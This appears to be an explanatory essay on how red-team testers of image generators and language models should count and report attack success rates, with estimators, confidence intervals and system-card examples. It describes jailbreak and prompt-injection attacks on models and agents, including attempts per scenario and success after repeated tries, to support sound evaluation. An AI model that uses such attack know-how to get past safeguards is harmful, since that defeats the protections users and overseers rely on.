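A tester can't know which measure later readers will need. One reader may want the chance that a single image is unsafe, and another may want the share of goals an attacker reaches in four tries. The tester can serve both by publishing the number of unsafe images for each goal and run, with enough detail about the test to interpret those numbers.

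### The minimum record

| Part of the record | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Goals | The full list, its source, and any goals left out |
| Counting rule | k and n for images, m for runs, and what changes between runs |
| Detector | Version, threshold, and error rates on labelled images from this test |
| Generator | Version, active safeguards, sampling settings, seeds and hardware |
| Search | Images generated before the final prompt, the stopping rule, and how the tester selected the final prompt or image |
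| Results | For each goal and run, the number of images requested, blocked and labelled unsafe |

The counts in the last row matter most, because readers can calculate many different success rates from them but can't recover the counts from one rate. A test with 100 goals and two runs needs only 200 sets of small numbers, which are easy to publish and don't spread any forbidden images. If the tester also publishes the detector's score for every image, readers can apply a different threshold.

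Blocked images need their own count because they can change the denominator, as they did in the *MMA-Diffusion* test of Midjourney.

Reported results should include the sampling settings because the best setting depends on the number of tries. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their models solved the most programming problems at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one try per problem, but at 0.8 when it had 100.

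Testers have to save these details during the test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. They ran new experiments because the data others had logged were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Calculating rates from the counts

Suppose an attack prompt produced N images, c of them unsafe, and a reader wants its any-of-n rate for some n no larger than N. The estimate, from the same formula that draws a success curve from stored outputs, is

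**1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n).**

Chen and colleagues proposed this estimator for code generation, where a problem counts as solved if any of several programs passes its tests. They generated 200 programs per problem and used them to estimate the success rate for up to 100 tries. For a k-of-n rule, the reader adds up the chances that a random selection of n images contains exactly j unsafe ones:

**Σ C(c, j) · C(N − c, n − j) / C(N, n), summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n.**

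If two of ten images are unsafe, the single-sample rate is 20%. There are 210 possible sets of four images, and 70 of them contain neither unsafe image, so the any-of-4 estimate is 140/210, or 66.7%. Both unsafe images appear in 28 sets, so the 2-of-4 estimate is 28/210, or 13.3%.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate into the binomial formula, instead of using the estimator above, gives a biased any-of-4 rate. For an observed 20%, the formula gives 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59.0%, which is correct if the true chance per image is also 20%. But even then, a tester who makes ten images won't always get exactly two unsafe ones. Averaged over all possible sets of ten, the formula gives 53.1%, while the estimator above gives exactly 59.0%.

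According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator assumes that the N samples are independent draws from the same prompt and that N is reasonably large relative to n. When N equals n, the estimate for each prompt can only be 0% or 100%, so it is right on average but noisy. The paper criticises work that uses the number of tests run on one program in place of the number of programs. A tester of image generators would make the same mistake by counting ten detector verdicts on one image as ten images.

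A search that stops at its first unsafe image also violates these assumptions, because N depends on the results. If every image has a 50% chance of being unsafe, the average c/N from such searches is 69%. To avoid this, the tester can generate a fixed number of new images from the final prompt.

A report also needs to give the counts separately for each run. In the earlier example with 32 images, goal C had no unsafe images out of four in run 1 and two out of four in run 2. If a tester picks two images from each run, the chance of at least one unsafe image is 83.3%. If the tester pools all eight images and picks four, the chance is 78.6%, because some picks include three or four images from run 1.

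### What a reader can recover without the counts

A single published rate still limits what the single-image rate can be. Suppose a share R of the prompts succeeds under a k-of-n rule. Each successful prompt has between k and n unsafe images, and each failed prompt has between none and k − 1. The share of unsafe images must therefore lie between

**kR/n and R + (1 − R)(k − 1)/n.**

For an any-of-4 rate of R, the share of unsafe images must lie between R/4 and R. The ASR-4 of 47.5% that Gao and colleagues measured for the MMA-Diffusion attack would be compatible with any share from 11.9% to 47.5%. A 2-of-4 rate of 47.5% would give limits of 23.8% and 60.6%. These limits apply to the images behind the published rate, so the share in a new set of images could fall outside them by chance.

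Even wide limits can show which of two rates is higher. In the horse-and-swan test by Shahgir and colleagues, which used a 3-of-5 rule, at least 54% of the images must have matched in the successful direction and at most 40% in the other. The rule may have exaggerated the difference, but it can't have created it, because the shares of matching images differed by at least 14 percentage points.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on its language model Claude 2. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. Kaur points out that the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience, cannot be calculated from these figures. But if a prompt counted when any of its five responses was harmful, the share was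 between 0.24% and 1.22% (4 to 20 of 1,640 responses).

### Intervals should reflect the number of goals

Suppose a tester tries an attack on 100 goals in two runs, with ten images per run, and gets these counts:

| Unsafe images in run 1 (of 10) | Unsafe images in run 2 (of 10) | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

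Of the 2,000 images, 480 (24%) are unsafe. Treating all 2,000 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 22.1% to 25.9%. This is far too narrow for a claim about other goals of the same kind, because 20 images for one goal provide little information about the next goal.

Resampling goals gives a better interval. A computer draws 100 goals at random from the list, allowing repeats, and keeps all the images and runs for each one. It then recalculates the success rate, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In this example, the interval would be about 17.9% to 30.1%, more than three times as wide.

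By the same calculation, adding goals narrows the interval much more than adding images per run. With 100 images per run instead of ten, the interval would shrink only from ±6.1 to ±6.0 percentage points, although treating the images as independent would give ±0.6. With ten times as many goals, it would shrink to ±1.9.

If the tester cares only about these 100 goals and these attack prompts, the correct interval is narrower, about 22.7% to 25.3%, because the only uncertainty is which images the generator happened to produce. The interval that treats all images as independent is too wide for this question and too narrow for a claim about new goals.

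#### Design effects and similar goals

Kaur measures the loss of information with a standard statistic called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs in a group and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated outputs to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the example, the design effect is about 10.8, so the 2,000 images carry about as much information as 185 independent ones.

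Goals can also resemble one another. If 520 prompts come from families of ten paraphrases, and the correlation ρ within each family is only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 274. In that case, the tester should resample whole families instead of single prompts.

Monteuuis and colleagues calculated their intervals as if every combination of prompt and seed were independent. For ten prompts with five seeds each, that assumption gives the interval of 67% to 89% around a success rate of 80%. But if the five seeds for a prompt always gave the same result, only ten outcomes would be independent, and the interval would be about 49% to 94%. The true interval is probably between these two.

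#### Comparing two attacks on the same goals

Reporting the result for each goal also makes comparisons between attacks more precise. Suppose attack A reaches 50 of 100 goals and attack B reaches 40. A reader who has only these totals and treats them as independent would estimate a difference of 10 percentage points, give or take 14, which is inconclusive. If the results for each goal show that all 40 of B's goals are among A's 50, the estimate becomes 10 points, give or take about 6. This is part of why Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the outcome of every request.

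They also warn that several responses within one run are not repeated trials of the whole procedure. This matters most for attacks like ICER, whose outcomes within a run are linked. The tester would have to repeat the complete run, because resampling the goals from a single run would not show how much a lucky start had helped.

### What zero successes can establish

When no attack succeeds, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives plus or minus zero, which is wrong. An exact calculation shows with 95% confidence that if n independent trials produce no successes, the success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. In Kaur's example of 520 prompts with no harmful result, the upper limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

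Finding no failures is less reassuring when the failure would be rare. If the true failure rate were 1%, a test with 520 prompts would find no failures only 0.5% of the time. If it were 0.1%, the test would find none 59.4% of the time, and the tester would need almost 3,000 prompts to reduce that to 5%.

Kaur also asks how strongly such a result favours a safer system over a more dangerous one. The evidence is weaker when failures are rare. Zero successes in 520 prompts are about 14 times as likely at a success rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the result barely helps to distinguish the two lower rates.

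Repeated images can make the upper limit look lower than it should be. Suppose a tester makes ten images for each of 100 goals and finds none unsafe. If the 1,000 images were independent, the limit would be 0.3%. But if a goal's images tend to be all safe or all unsafe, the tester effectively has only 100 trials, and the limit is close to 3%.

When a detector flags no images, the result limits only the share of images that the detector would flag, so the upper limit for nudity also depends on how much nudity the detector misses. With the detection rates from *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, 520 independent images without a flag would put that limit at about 1% with NudeNet but about 10% with Q16.

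#### When an attack searches for a weakness

For attacks that learn from their failures, the unit to count is the whole search. Kaur argues that an expert who tries 100 prompts, basing each on the last, has made one trial. The 100 prompts are the attempt budget, and the sample size is the number of times the whole search is restarted from scratch. Counting each prompt as a separate trial would make a failed search look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

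A failed search is informative only if the attack would probably have succeeded on an unsafe system. Kaur therefore recommends testing the attack on a system known to be vulnerable. For image generators, this could be the same generator without its safeguards.

The attack must also fail on systems that are acceptably safe. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed search then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, even five failed searches multiply those odds by only 7.6.

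However many attacks fail, a better one might still succeed. The software developer Willison (2026) made this point about 6,000 failed attempts to hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions. If those attempts were independent, they would put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%, but would not rule out success with a more sophisticated method.

### Where the published recommendations conflict

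Chouldechova and colleagues published recommendations in 2025, and four papers from 2026 added more detailed ones. All five papers recommend that testers explain how they counted, but differ in emphasis.

| Paper | Main result to report | Repeats and seeds | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | A precisely defined quantity that suits the threat model | No specific rule | Performance for each system and attack |
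| Nguyen and colleagues | Success at several budgets, with matched baselines | All seeds, and repeats of the complete run | Version, instructions, threshold and checks against human labels |
| Maple and colleagues | Rate for every setting, with the mean, best and union | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Monteuuis and colleagues | Share of prompts on which all k verdicts agree | Seeds are secondary | k and the judge's temperature |
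| Kaur | Exact counts and an upper limit for each kind of harm | Outputs per prompt and how alike they are | No specific rule |

Recommendations conflict most sharply on how many repeated tries must succeed. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend counting a success only when all k verdicts agree, with k above 5, while Maple and colleagues recommend the union, which needs only one success. For a prompt that works half the time, ten tries would give a success rate of 0.1% under the first rule and 99.9% under the second. Readers could compare papers that followed different recommendations only if the papers also reported the counts, which would let readers calculate either figure.

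Monteuuis and colleagues also disagree with Nguyen and colleagues about seeds. They consider seeds secondary because their attacks ranked the same across seeds, but they advise averaging absolute rates over at least three seeds. In their own results, one attack's success rate varied by 50 percentage points between seeds, which they attribute partly to having only ten prompts. Given that variation, and because recording seeds takes almost no effort, the stricter advice from Nguyen and colleagues is better.

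The target model's temperature can matter much more under an any-success rule, as the any-of-49 results from Chouldechova and colleagues show. Monteuuis and colleagues say that papers need not report temperature, because it changed their success rates by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction, but they did not use an any-success rule for their final evaluation. Even an 18-point change could reverse many published rankings.

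Even with standard settings, the detector's error rates can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detector's performance separately for each system and attack, but few papers do.

### A system card with several attempt counts

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives success rates for prompt injection after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Prompt injection is the kind of hidden-instruction attack that CAISI also tested on AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks covering 37 scenarios.

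| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

A reader can learn much more from three points on the curve than from one. If every scenario had been equally difficult, Fable 5's 0.6% would have grown to about 8.6% after 15 attempts instead of 6.5%. Rounding can't explain this difference, so some scenarios must have been easier to attack than others.

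Anthropic also gives the raw counts for Fable 5.1, where attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 trials, or 0.07%. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16%. But the trials all come from the same 37 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is greater. Readers could estimate this uncertainty if they had the number of successes for each scenario.

The card defines its figures as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within a given number of attempts. This definition leaves unclear whether ten attempts are ten different attacks or repeats of the same one. The 1.0% must be an average of estimated probabilities rather than the share of scenarios breached, because one breached scenario out of 37 would be 2.7%.

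The attacks were also fixed in advance. Gray Swan chose ones that had worked on several models, whereas a real attacker could adapt to Fable 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them, and its comparison leaves out models that participants in Gray Swan's competitions had attacked directly.

#### Other counting rules in the same card

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic uses averages. It sent 61 malicious requests to Mythos 5.1 in a coding tool, ten times each, and reports that the model refused 90.3% of the time. That means about 59 of the 610 attempts got past the model. Depending on how those attempts were distributed, anywhere from six to 59 of the 61 requests succeeded at least once, so the any-of-10 rate could be anything from 9.8% to 96.7%. The 90.3% is therefore a different kind of figure from the prompt-injection results, and the two can't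 be compared directly.

In a test with 300 harmful election requests, Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless responses to 99.67% of them, with a margin of ±0.66 points. Several other scores in the same table are 100% with no margin. These scores differ from 99.67% by only one response in 300, and even with a score of 100%, the harmful rate could still be as high as 1%.

The differences can be much larger with more attempts. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a single prompt-injection attempt on an agent that operates a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A reader who saw only the single-attempt figure would have badly underestimated what a persistent attacker could do.

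Such detail is still unusual. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the outcomes were related.

### A model results table

The table below uses the imagined test with 100 goals and two runs of ten images each, plus an imagined baseline of 20 images per goal from the unchanged prompt. In the baseline, 80 goals have no unsafe images, ten goals have two unsafe images each, and for the other ten goals half the images are unsafe. The attack rewrites each prompt without generating images first, so both rows have the same number of images. The brackets contain approximate 95% intervals from resampling goals.

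| Prompt | Single image | Any of 4 | At least 2 of 4 | Any of 8, four from each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.0% (3–9%) | 13.3% (7–19%) | 7.4% (3–12%) | 16.5% (10–23%) |
| Attack | 24.0% (18–30%) | 42.9% (35–51%) | 27.4% (20–35%) | 52.2% (44–61%) |

For the unchanged prompt, the last column uses any eight of the 20 images, because there is no attack procedure to restart. The attack's success rate is four times that of the unchanged prompt with one image and about three times with eight. A paper would publish the counts for each goal alongside the table so that readers could calculate other columns.

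When there is room for only one figure, such as in an abstract, a single sentence can state the rule:

**"Against [generator, version and safeguards], [attack] reached R% of G goals (95% interval L–U%, resampling goals), where a goal counts if at least k of n images in any of m runs score above t on [detector], after s images per goal during the search."**

For the attack in the table, with NudeNet as the detector, a report of the result could read: "Against Generator X 2.0 with its prompt filter on, the attack reached 52% of 100 goals (95% interval 44–61%, resampling goals). A goal counts as reached if at least one of four images in either of two runs scores above 0.6 on NudeNet. The search generated no images."
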